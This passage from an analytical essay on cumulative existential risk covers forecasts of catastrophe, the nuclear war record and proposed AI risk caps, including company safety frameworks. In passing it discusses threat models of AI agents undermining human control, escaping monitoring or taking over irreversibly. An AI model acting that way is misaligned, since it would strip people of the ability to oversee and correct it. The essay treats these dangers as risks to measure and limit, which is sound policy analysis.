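| Christiano, November 2026, if developers go at full speed | about 50% in 3 years | 20.6% |
| Turner | 1 in 3 in 10 years | 4.0% |
| Greenblatt | 35–40% by 2040 | 3.0–3.6% |
| Hinton | 20% in 20 years | 1.1% |

The last column converts each forecast to a yearly rate, which may not match what the person believes about next year. Greenblatt thinks AI could fully automate AI research by about 2030 or 2031. If hardly any of the risk comes before 2031, the yearly risk is very low until then and 4% to 5% for the next ten years. The forecasts also cover different events. Humanity could lose control to AI systems without dying out, and Shlegeris's 20% includes wars and pandemics from which the world might recover.

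### Clancy's peril rate

A forecast for a single date gives only an average rate, but forecasts for several dates show whether forecasters expect the rate to rise or fall. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) used forecasts for several dates to study engineered viruses rather than AI, asking whether speeding up science would do more harm than good if it also led to such viruses sooner.

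The forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 170 participants were about half subject experts and half "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, debating with one another and revising their answers. One question was about the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' median answers were 1.22% by the end of 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100.

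The first step is to turn these into chances of avoiding such a pandemic, which are 98.78%, 92% and 89.75%. Dividing 92 by 98.78 gives 93.1%, the chance of getting from 2030 to 2050 without one, given that none has happened by 2030. Spread evenly over twenty years, that is a risk of about 0.35% a year. The same steps for each period give Clancy's figures:

| Group | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
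|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Subject experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

Both groups expected the yearly risk to rise and later fall, which Clancy takes as weak evidence for a "time of perils", a limited period of unusually high risk. Most of the changes are smaller than the spread of opinion among the forecasters, and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. The figures are also medians, and different people may have given the median answers for 2050 and 2100, so the experts' sevenfold fall after 2050 may not match what any one of them believed.

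Most people would probably survive the event these rates describe, so Clancy's model uses the extra yearly chance that any one person dies. The tournament's answers imply a chance between 0.002% and 0.04%. In Clancy's preferred model, science does more good than harm as long as that chance stays below 0.12%, so leaving extinction aside, the experts' and superforecasters' answers both favor science. But the experts' implied yearly extinction risk was 140 times the superforecasters', and in one version of the model the experts' figure is high enough that faster science is not worth the risk for anyone who values the long-run future at more than a hundred years of present welfare.

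Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, or about 0.005% and 0.04% a year. They gave those answers in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Christiano's September estimate for a single year is higher than the experts' estimate for the rest of the century, but his is for loss of control, which is a broader category than extinction.

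### Why an average rate gives the wrong total

When forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred, averaging the yearly rates and compounding the average overstates the total risk. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving 200 years is 13%. At 0.01% it is 98%. The overall chance is halfway between them, 56%. The average of the two rates is 0.505% a year, and at that rate the chance of surviving 200 years is 36%.

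| Years | Chance of surviving, even odds on 1% or 0.01% | Chance of surviving at a constant 0.505% | Risk in the following year, even odds at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 0.48% |
| 100 | 68% | 60% | 0.28% |
| 200 | 56% | 36% | 0.13% |
| 500 | 48% | 8% | 0.02% |

The difference arises because survival is evidence about the rate. Imagine a thousand worlds, half with each rate. After 200 years, 67 of the 500 dangerous worlds are left, along with 490 of the 500 safer ones. Someone in a surviving world should therefore put the chance of being in a dangerous one at 12% instead of 50%, and the risk for the next year at 0.13%. Anyone who compounds 0.505% for two centuries ignores this evidence. In the 1990s, the economist Martin Weitzman made the same point about interest rates. If we don't know the right discount rate, the lowest plausible one matters most for the distant future,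 because only at that rate do distant benefits keep much of their value.

The correction does not make anyone safer. In the dangerous half of the worlds, the chance of catastrophe over 200 years is still 87%. Over ten years, the correction is too small to matter, so it is no reason to worry less about the next decade.

Uncertainty about the yearly rate does affect how to read forecasts. Someone who believes the risk is constant, but doesn't know how high it is, will give cumulative forecasts that level off over time. Clancy's method would turn these into a falling yearly rate. The drop in the experts' rate after 2050 may therefore partly reflect uncertainty, and need not mean that they expected the danger to pass. But uncertainty about a constant rate cannot make the implied rate rise, so the increases in the experts' rate from 0.18% to 0.35%, and in Christiano's from 4% to 5.9%, must reflect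 a belief that the danger itself would grow.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the best available test of how much people can learn from a clean record. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk had been 3.6% every year, there would have been a 5% chance of getting through the next 81 years without a nuclear war. At any higher constant rate, the chance would have been lower still. This is what statisticians mean when they say that the record excludes rates above 3.6% at 95% confidence. (Starting the count in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, moves the limit to 3.8%.)

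That easily allows for the 1% rate considered earlier, which would produce a clean 81-year record 44% of the time. A 0.1% rate would do so 92% of the time. Someone who began with even odds on 1% and 0.01% should now lower the chance of the 1% rate only from 50% to 31%.

A best guess based on the record depends on which rates seemed plausible beforehand. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a risk of 1 in 83, or 1.2%, for the coming year. Another standard starting assumption, also reasonable, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives about half that risk, 0.6%.

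The 3.6% limit also assumes a constant rate, but the risk was almost certainly higher in 1962 than in 1995. The record limits only the cumulative hazard over the 81 years, which was probably below 3.0. John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one out of three and even". A year that dangerous is compatible with the record if most other years were much safer.

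In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for co-inventing public-key cryptography, tried a more informative approach borrowed from engineers who assess nuclear reactors. They can't count meltdowns of a design that has never melted down, so they break a meltdown into steps, some of which have happened, and multiply the chances of each step together.

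Hellman applied this to one route to war, a crisis like the one over Cuba. In about fifty years, three events could have started such a crisis, a rate of 6% a year. One of them did, so the rate of crises was 2% a year. Hellman assumed a 10% to 50% chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10% to 50% chance that this would escalate to full-scale war. Multiplying the 2% by both low figures gives a 0.02% chance of full-scale war each year, and multiplying it by both high figures gives 0.5%. Over a century, these come to 2% and 39%.

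The first two numbers are based on history, though on very little of it. The other two are judgements, and they account for the whole 25-fold range. The 81 years without a failure can't narrow it much, since a record that long had a 98% chance at the bottom of the range and a 67% chance at the top. The estimate also leaves out other routes, such as a false alarm in peacetime. For the risk from all causes, Hellman has suggested about 1% a year, by a rougher argument. Deterrence's record is strong evidence against 10% a year, because at that rate it would be expected to fail within about a decade. At 0.1% it would be expected to last about a thousand years, which Hellman finds too optimistic for a system run by fallible people, but the case against that rate depends mostly on how one interprets the near misses.

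### Near misses

At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain reportedly wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided it was a false alarm and reported it as one.

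These stories can support opposite conclusions, because they suggest both that war has been close several times and that something stopped it every time. Suppose there have been ten serious near misses since 1945. Since none led to war, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a chance above 26% that each near miss leads to war. Ten near misses in 81 years, at 26% each, give a rate of 3.2% a year, almost the same limit as before. So counting near misses hardly changes the highest rate we should take seriously.

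The record of near misses makes very low yearly rates harder to believe. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 0.01%, only about one near miss in 1,200 would lead to war. Odds that low are hard to defend for the incident in which a submarine captain wanted to fire. They are easier to defend for the 1983 false alarm, because Petrov's superiors and the Soviet leadership would also have had to believe the warning. The dispute between 1% and 0.1% is therefore largely about how many further safeguards stood between each incident and a war, which historians can study.

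### Only survivors can look back

One objection is that all such records are worthless as evidence, because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to observe it. Whatever the true risk, anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived so far. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this effect hides evidence of the disasters most dangerous to us, such as giant asteroid impacts in the recent geological past.

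The objection is weak for nuclear war, because even a very large war would probably leave many survivors. Hundreds of millions of people could be alive to look back on it, so the absence of such a war from our history is ordinary evidence about the risk.

The objection that we could only have observed our own survival has more force for an AI takeover that leaves nobody alive than for a catastrophe with survivors. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests a reply. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could only have observed a miss, but would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss, since this outcome is far more likely if they did. People alive in 1945 could have written down their odds on a high and a low yearly risk, and those who lived to 2026 have good reason to shift their odds towards the low one. The reply works less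 well for asteroids millions of years ago, which could have prevented people from ever existing.

Even someone who rejects Leslie's reply should accept the 56% in the earlier example, because it is a prediction, made before the 200 years begin, of the share of possible worlds that survive. The dispute affects only what the survivors should think afterwards. They would put the next year's risk at 0.13% if they count their survival as evidence, and leave it at 0.505% if they don't.

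### Why a clean AI record says less

AI has a much shorter record than nuclear weapons. No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, but four safe years rule out only yearly risks above 53%. Even that limit assumes that the systems of 2022 and 2026 are equally dangerous. The way a nuclear war might start has changed fairly little since 1945, but a new generation of AI can have dangerous abilities that earlier systems lacked, and the safe record of those earlier systems doesn't cover them.

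One crude way to allow for this is to give old evidence less weight. If a safe year counts for half as much with each year that passes, the whole record can never count for more than 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two years. No number of safe years would then exclude a yearly risk of 78% or less. If old evidence loses only a tenth of its weight each year, the record can grow to ten years' worth and the limit falls to 26%, which is still far too high to be reassuring. The actual risk may be far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than the absence of a catastrophe.

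Incidents are one alternative to a yearly rate, as near misses are for nuclear war. Christiano wrote in the September statement that public evidence from recent incidents had made AI agents undermining human control more than a theoretical possibility. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes a stronger claim from Toronto that events so far are roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad would happen". As with Petrov, the seriousness of an incident depends on how many safeguards were left.

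Hellman's method can also be applied to AI. Christiano told Patel that there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. Patel's introduction adds that, in Christiano's view, no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. One third times one half is 17%, which fits "significantly more" than 10%. The match is loose, because several approaches together might do better than any one of them, and a loss of control might take longer than a year to become a takeover. More importantly, both of Christiano's numbers are judgements about a technology that doesn't exist yet, whereas two of Hellman's four came from counting past events.

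## How much total risk do existing and proposed limits allow?

The total AI risk allowed by a monthly or per-model limit depends on how many months, models and companies the limit covers. The most explicit proposal so far is the 1% monthly limit mentioned at the start, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The group suggests it as one of four ways the US government could slow the most advanced AI development. The others are a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, and a ban on doing AI research with models less than about nine months old.

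Under the risk cap, outside assessors would get the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of the estimates to judge whether the company meets the cap. Assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because a failure would be irreversible. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal arrangement if a government could run it well, because a company could meet the cap by switching to safer methods as well as by slowing down.

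### Where 1% a month comes from

The group derived a monthly risk for each company from a total risk. In its example, getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group supposes that the safety regime could reduce this chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Spread over three leading companies, 40% comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

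Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. At a 1% risk per company-month, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%. (A total of exactly 40% would require 0.94% per company-month.) A 75% total risk over the same 54 company-months works out to 2.5% per company-month, so the cap would cut the monthly risk by about 60%.

However, the transition takes 18 months at full speed, and the regime is meant to slow it down. The group thinks the United States could gain "at most a year or so" by acting alone. Adding twelve months makes 30 months, or 90 company-months, over which the same 1% cap permits a total risk of 60%. Keeping the total at 40% over 30 months would require a cap of about 0.57%. Adding two companies to the original 18 months would also make 90 company-months, and so permit the same 60%.

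| Companies, each at 1% a month | 18 months | 30 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 26% | 70% |
| 3 | 42% | 60% | 97% |
| 5 | 60% | 78% | 99.8% |

The last column matters because the group hopes for an international agreement, which it thinks could provide years or even decades of extra time. To keep the total risk from three companies at 40% over a decade, the cap would have to be about 0.14% a month for each company. These totals are upper limits, and the actual risk might be well below them if companies slowed down.

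The 1% is also an average. The group expects less risk early in the transition than late, so it would set the legal maximum for any one month higher than 1%. Suppose each company runs a 0.5% risk for nine months and 1.5% for the next nine. The total is still 42%. But a law that capped every month at 1.5% would allow companies to run that risk for all 18 months, which would bring the total to 56%. To hold companies to the average, someone would have to keep a running total of the risk each one has taken.

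All these figures treat the companies' failures as independent. If the three companies' models shared every dangerous flaw, the 18-month total would be 17%, the same as for a single company.

Deciding what to count is also difficult. A takeover would probably happen in stages, and the group mentions markers as different as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own datacentre and the deaths of more than a billion people. Governments might lose the power to intervene long before the later events, so assessors who counted only those events could report low monthly risks while humans were losing control.

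Members of the AI Futures Project spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals and say they are highly uncertain about both how fast the transition will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe. They expect companies to put pressure on the assessors, and they worry that a hostile government could use such subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. A cap on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to invest in long-run safety research. The group thinks even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve.

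### Aircraft and reactors

The group would allow a one-in-a-hundred chance of something much worse than a plane crash. "In one sense, this threshold is enormously high," it writes, comparing it with the limit set by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The aviation limit is per hour, while the 1% risk is per month, so the ten-million-fold difference between the raw numbers is misleading. A risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, or 14,000 times the aviation limit. That gap is still huge, and it doesn't account for how much worse it would be to lose control of the future than to lose an aircraft.

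Nuclear regulators use longer periods. Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show that the chance of core damage, in which the reactor fuel overheats and starts to break down, is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The limit for a large release of radioactivity is one in a million. French regulators are often stricter, while British ones rely less on fixed numbers and require operators to reduce risk until further cuts would cost far more than they are worth. A 1% monthly risk is 1,200 times the American core damage limit for the same length of time.

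Multiplying these limits by the number of flight hours or reactors gives the total risk they allow. We use round figures of 100 million airliner flight hours a year (probably a little high), 95 American power reactors and 400 worldwide.

| Limit | Yearly exposure | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic aircraft failure, 1 in a billion per flight hour | 100 million hours | One event every 10 years for each type of failure |
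| Core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 95 American reactors | One event every 105 years |
| The same limit applied worldwide | 400 reactors | One event every 25 years |
| Large release, 1 in a million per reactor-year | 400 reactors | One event every 2,500 years |
| AI takeover, 1% per company-month | 3 companies | A 30% chance each year of an event that can happen only once |

The FAA applies its aviation limit separately to each way an aircraft could fail catastrophically, such as a loss of all flight controls. Its engineers have traditionally assumed that each aircraft has about a hundred such possible failures. If every system only just met the limit, the world would have ten such disasters a year, but most systems are far safer than the limit requires.

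"One event every 25 years" makes sense as a description of core damage because core damage can happen repeatedly. Insurers can pool the losses, and regulators can check the limit against experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which at the American limit should have produced about two damaged cores. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The industry as a whole has therefore exceeded the limit, and after each accident regulators tightened the rules for the reactors still running.

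If assessors put a company's risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 1% a month and the truth is 3%, the error may not show up until the takeover happens, and no run of safer years afterwards can bring the average back down. A government can still cap the total probability, as the AI Futures Project did when it started from 40%. But the cap would have to cover all companies and months together, since each adds to the same total.

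### What companies and regulators add up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, comes closest to assessing a company's risk as a whole. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models together, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. The Risk Report must assess the "absolute" risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) from each kind of threat, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

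AI developers usually publish a system card, which describes the abilities and safety of one new model. GovAI, a research institute, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Risk Reports go further by assessing overall risk and giving the reasons for continuing. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that the law require both from other developers too, with a system card for each major release and a risk report at least every six months.

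Anthropic's policy sets no numerical limit on risk. In each report, the company reviews the safeguards it changed and the internal models it put into use since the last one, but it doesn't add the risk in one report to the risk in the next. The policy therefore doesn't limit how many periods of "low" risk the company may run.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating covers the total expected harm from two models, Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, according to a LessWrong commentary, *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). But "low" has no stated probability or time period.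 Over five years there would be ten to twenty such reports. If "low" means 1% per report, the total risk is 10% to 18%. If it means 0.01%, the total risk is at most 0.2%.

Anthropic was more specific about new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it put the chance of a catastrophe at up to 1 in 50 per decade, with some estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. It estimated a 1–10% chance that each group capable of an attack would try to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody would then use the weapon or let it escape. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade, which matches the published range if there are about ten such groups.

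The commentator thezvi thinks these odds are too low, especially for an accidental escape. Even so, this kind of statement is the most useful in the report for calculating cumulative risk, because it specifies a time period. At 1 in 50 per decade, the risk over a century is 18%. The event would be far worse than COVID-19, though Anthropic considers it implausible that a pathogen alone could cause human extinction.

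Past entries in such an account can also prove wrong. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that about 133 million exchanges with contractors had run without its biological weapons filters for almost a year, because of a mislabelled setting. Anyone keeping a running total would then have had to raise the figures for those months. Outside reviewers may also disagree with an entry from the start. Anthropic's February report claimed that its models posed a very low catastrophic risk by automating research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

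OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their frameworks on thresholds for what a single model can do. OpenAI's framework from April 2025 calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind's from September 2025 has similar levels. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. That seriously restricted one model, but a company could apply its framework faithfully to ten models in a row without ever estimating their combined risk.

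The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act, also addresses risk mainly one model at a time. A developer that signs it assesses the systemic risks of each model it sells, decides whether they are acceptable and reports to the EU's AI Office. The developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, which need not include a probability per year.

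Experts seem to want frequent checks, but researchers have not asked them about total risk. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024. They asked how far participants agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. Participants supported checking AI systems against thresholds at regular intervals (average score 1.41) and whenever a company releases a new version (1.30). None of the statements concerned risk added up over time or across companies. The survey defined risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm but specified no time period, so two people could agree on a limit of 0.1% while having different periods in mind.

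Participants leaned towards basing AI limits on those from fields such as aviation and nuclear power (0.61), but leaned slightly more towards the view that such limits might not apply to AI (0.82). They agreed more strongly that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44) and that nobody has reliable methods for estimating the risks (1.23). The average response was zero on whether the lack of reliable methods rules out a strict rule, such as forbidding the release of any system over the limit. Schuett and colleagues warn that they did not ask participants whether thresholds were a good idea, and that the survey may have implied they were.

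### When the baseline moves

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to a baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines in use, including what people can do without AI, the models available in a past year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to the competitor baseline, explicitly or implicitly. These included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

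If a limit compares each new model with the risk already present, total risk can grow large through small increases. Suppose AI starts with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and companies follow a rule that each new model may raise the existing risk by at most a twentieth. With twelve releases a year, each raising the risk by the full amount, the yearly risk is 1.8% after one year, 5.8% after three and 18.7% after five. The cumulative risk over those five years is about 21%, even counting each year at its starting rate, compared with 5% at a constant 1%. If companies instead compared every release with the models of 2023, the allowed increase would always be measured from the same level, and the yearly risk could not keep compounding.

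Williams and colleagues call this gradual version a "boiling frog" effect, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". The change can also be sudden. If three companies each impose a 0.1% yearly risk, the combined risk is about 0.3%. If one drops its safeguards and its risk goes to 0.5%, the total rises to about 0.7%. If the other two then relax theirs and go to 0.4% each, they are still safer than the first company, which is what OpenAI has promised in such a case, but the total rises to about 1.3%. Together, the two that responded add about 0.6 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.4 from the first company.

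The developers compare a new model's risk with that of existing models partly because it is easier to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one than to estimate the absolute probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. OpenAI also argues that once a competitor has released an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's own safeguards have a limited effect on the risk to the world. It says it would relax them only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would announce the change.

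Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and colleagues suspect that cost matters too, although no framework mentions it.

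The strength of these arguments depends on the danger. If a terrorist can already get the same help with a weapon from a rival developer's unguarded model, a second unguarded model may add little risk. Williams and colleagues read the EU Code as allowing a similar argument for security against theft, where developers may compare their model with models that anyone can download. They find it less clear whether developers may make the same comparison for other safeguards.

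The argument is much weaker for loss of control. A rival's badly monitored system doesn't make a company's own system less likely to escape, so the two risks add unless the systems share a flaw. Harmful accidents also become more common as more people use risky models. A company that wants to match a rival's safeguards also has to know what they are. In 2025 Anthropic could not be certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, and it would know much less about a rival's model.

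A company may also have helped create the baseline. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere. Competitors train on its models' answers and pick up its research, and its success attracts investment to the whole field. Some of the "risk already present" when Anthropic assesses its next model therefore comes from its earlier models, but a comparison with competitors counts that risk as the competitors' own.

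If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, its Risk Report must describe how the company compares with them, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. These steps expose the reasoning to criticism, but the board and the trust could still approve the same small increase in risk every six months.

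## Is it enough that the risk in each period is small?

Neither the AI Futures Project's cap nor the companies' own frameworks limit how many times a company may take the risk they allow. There are good reasons to judge risk one period at a time, though the total grows so quickly that the missing limit looks like an oversight. Some of these reasons apply even to a danger that could end humanity.

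### Benefits, sunk risk and the chance to stop

Benefits add up over time, just as risks do. A company that runs a model for another year exposes the world to another year of danger and gives its customers another year of use, so it would be unfair to compare a century of risk with one year of benefit.

A simple model shows how to make the comparison. Suppose AI makes each year better by a fraction g for as long as it is running, and adds a yearly extinction risk r. All other dangers together would end humanity at a rate of d a year, so without AI humanity would last 1/d years on average. Running AI for one more year gains the equivalent of g years of ordinary life, and costs r × 1/d years in expectation. The extra year is worth the risk if

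g > r/d

If d is 0.1%, the figure in the Stern Review, humanity will last another thousand years on average. Each year with an AI risk of 0.01% then shortens that expected future by a tenth of a year, so AI would have to make life at least 10% better to compensate. If the risk is 1% a year, each year shortens it by ten years, and AI would have to make life eleven times as good.

Running AI forever yields (1 + g)/(r + d) years' worth of ordinary life on average, and never running it yields 1/d. The first is larger exactly when g > r/d. So people who decide one year at a time reach the same answer as people who decide once for all time, provided they count the whole future that each year's risk endangers. This assumes that the rates are constant and that the benefits end when the AI does, but it shows that judging one period at a time isn't necessarily short-sighted. The proposed limits don't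 work this way, though. The 1% monthly cap came from an estimate of what a safety regime could achieve, without comparing a month's benefits with its risk.

Past risk also can't be undone. A society that has survived ten years at a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe has run a total risk of 9.6%, but its risk in the eleventh year is still 1%. If the first year was worth the risk and nothing else has changed, the eleventh is too, even though it takes the total past 10%.

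A critic can object that this reasoning would also justify the eleventh year and eventually the hundredth, by which time society has accepted a 63% risk. In the model above there is nothing wrong with that, because if every year is worth its risk, the whole series is too. It is a problem if people approve each year only because its risk is below some acceptable level, without asking what the year is worth. They may then accept a 1% risk a hundred times in a row, although nobody would have accepted a 63% risk.

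A third argument is that later people can stop. The 63% figure assumes that everyone carries on for a century whatever they learn. If there is a 10% chance after each safe year that people give up the dangerous technology for good, the total risk is only 9.2%, even with no time limit. If that chance is 1%, the total is 50%. The argument therefore depends on how likely people are to stop. With AI, stopping could become less likely as economies come to depend on it, and would be impossible after a loss of control.

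Thorstad gives further reasons to doubt that later generations will keep their risks low. Each generation suffers only a tiny part of the harm from extinction, people are impatient and only somewhat altruistic, and no generation can punish the ones that come after it. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per generation and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. (This assumes that later generations must make up for past risk, but they will exist only if the present generation survives, and then they have nothing to make up for.) Ord, commenting on Thorstad's paper, praised this discussion and mentioned one remedy, a constitution for humanity that gives each generation a smaller share of a fixed total risk than the one before.

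### What can people today control?

Thorstad's *Three mistakes* makes the fullest case for concentrating on nearby periods. It was a working paper in 2023, and *Ethics* published the final version as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (Thorstad, 2024). It criticizes how philosophers value work against existential risk and does not propose any limit, but its argument about control is directly relevant to what a limit should cover.

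The main example is again Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) is worth a hundred million lives. He gets this number by imagining a billion people on Earth for another billion years, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each, and multiplying by 10^−8.

The multiplication works only if the 10^−8 is a cut in *cumulative* risk over the whole billion years. A person saved from extinction this century doesn't bring 10^16 lives into being if humanity dies out in the next. Thorstad's limit of about two in a million per century comes from giving humanity a 10^−8 chance of lasting ten million centuries:

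(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8

The solution is r = 1.84 in a million. Ord's estimate for the present century, one in six, is about 90,000 times higher. Thorstad's working paper gives r = 1.6 in a million, at which humanity's chance of survival would be about eleven times the target, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

Thorstad thinks that talking about "reductions" makes it hard to see how large a cut that is. A "10% reduction" in a 20% risk usually means a relative cut, to 18%. It can also mean an absolute cut of ten percentage points, to 10%, which is the kind of cut Bostrom needs.

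Thorstad's other point, that people today have little control over distant centuries, can greatly change a calculation. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who study biological risks, estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by one hundredth of its level over a future of a million years. Thorstad reworked the estimate for a programme that cuts the risk only in the present century. If the risk of extinction from all causes is 20% per century, the benefit is five times smaller, because humanity would last about five centuries on average and the programme affects only one of them. At a risk of 1% per century, the benefit is a hundred times smaller.

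### The replies to Thorstad

Ord agrees that later centuries have to be very safe for humanity to last a billion years, but argues that the people who reduce today's risk need not be the ones who make them safe. They only have to get humanity through this century, after which the risk might fall for other reasons. If P is the chance that humanity lasts a billion years given that it survives this century, then cutting this century's risk by x raises the overall chance of lasting that long by x × P.

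In Ord's view, Bostrom's estimate needs only a small chance, such as one in a million, that the risk will fall to about one in a billion a year. Rates that low occur in nature, since the nautilus and its relatives have survived for around 500 million years. At one in a billion a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting the full period, which makes P about 3.7 × 10^−7. To raise the overall chance by 10^−8, people would have to cut this century's risk by 2.7 percentage points, for example from 16.7% to 14%. That would be a big achievement, but far smaller than a 90,000-fold cut in every century. If the chance of reaching such safety is one in ten instead of one in a million, they would need to cut this century's risk by only about one in four million. Ord's own guess for the chance of reaching such safety is well above one in a million.

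So the size of the task depends almost entirely on P. A reader made a similar point about *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad's blog version of the argument. Thorstad replied that people who expect risk to fall need to argue for it, because "assignments of probability are not arguments". On a common view, technology causes the risk, and technology is advancing fast. Another of Thorstad's papers, *High Risk, Low Reward*, discusses whether a lasting fall in risk is plausible.

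The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) takes the opposite view of where the burden of proof lies. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that, if people prevent one catastrophe, nothing else destroys humanity before risk falls that low. Preventing the catastrophe is then a hundred times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed. But some estimates of the number of possible future people run to 10^52, and dividing that by a hundred hardly matters. To cancel stakes that large, the chance of a long future would have to fall as fast as the number of people in it grows, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no reason to be sure that it does.

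One commenter objected that this changes the case for reducing risk, which used to rest on the claim that dangerous technology could kill a great many future people, but now also requires a technology, probably advanced AI, that can permanently remove nearly every other danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, puts the chance of something securing humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered, "Just my subjective judgement." The reply makes a better argument against assuming a constant rate. Superintelligence might be impossible, or people might survive its creation once and for all, and in either case its danger would not recur every century.

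These replies mostly don't affect the point about control, because they are also about what people can do in this century. But they are a reason not to set a limit on one period's risk without considering the periods after it. In the model above, an extra 1% of risk this year shortens the expected future by 1% of 1/d, the average future that remains. If later dangers are ten times smaller than the Stern Review assumed, that future is ten times longer, and a year of AI has to bring ten times the benefit to justify the same risk. A society that expects its descendants to be safe should therefore accept less risk now than one that expects them to be in constant danger.

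### Cutting the period short

Any risk can look acceptable if it is measured over a short enough period. Suppose a regulator ignores every probability below 1 in 10,000 without specifying a period, and a company's operations carry a steady 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. The daily risk is about 1 in 36,000, so the regulator would ignore it if it assessed each day separately.

| Period of the report | Risk in that period | Below 1 in 10,000? |
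|---|---|---|
| Year | 1% | No |
| Month | 0.084% | No |
| Week | 0.019% | No |
| Day | 0.0028% | Yes |
| Hour | 0.00011% | Yes |

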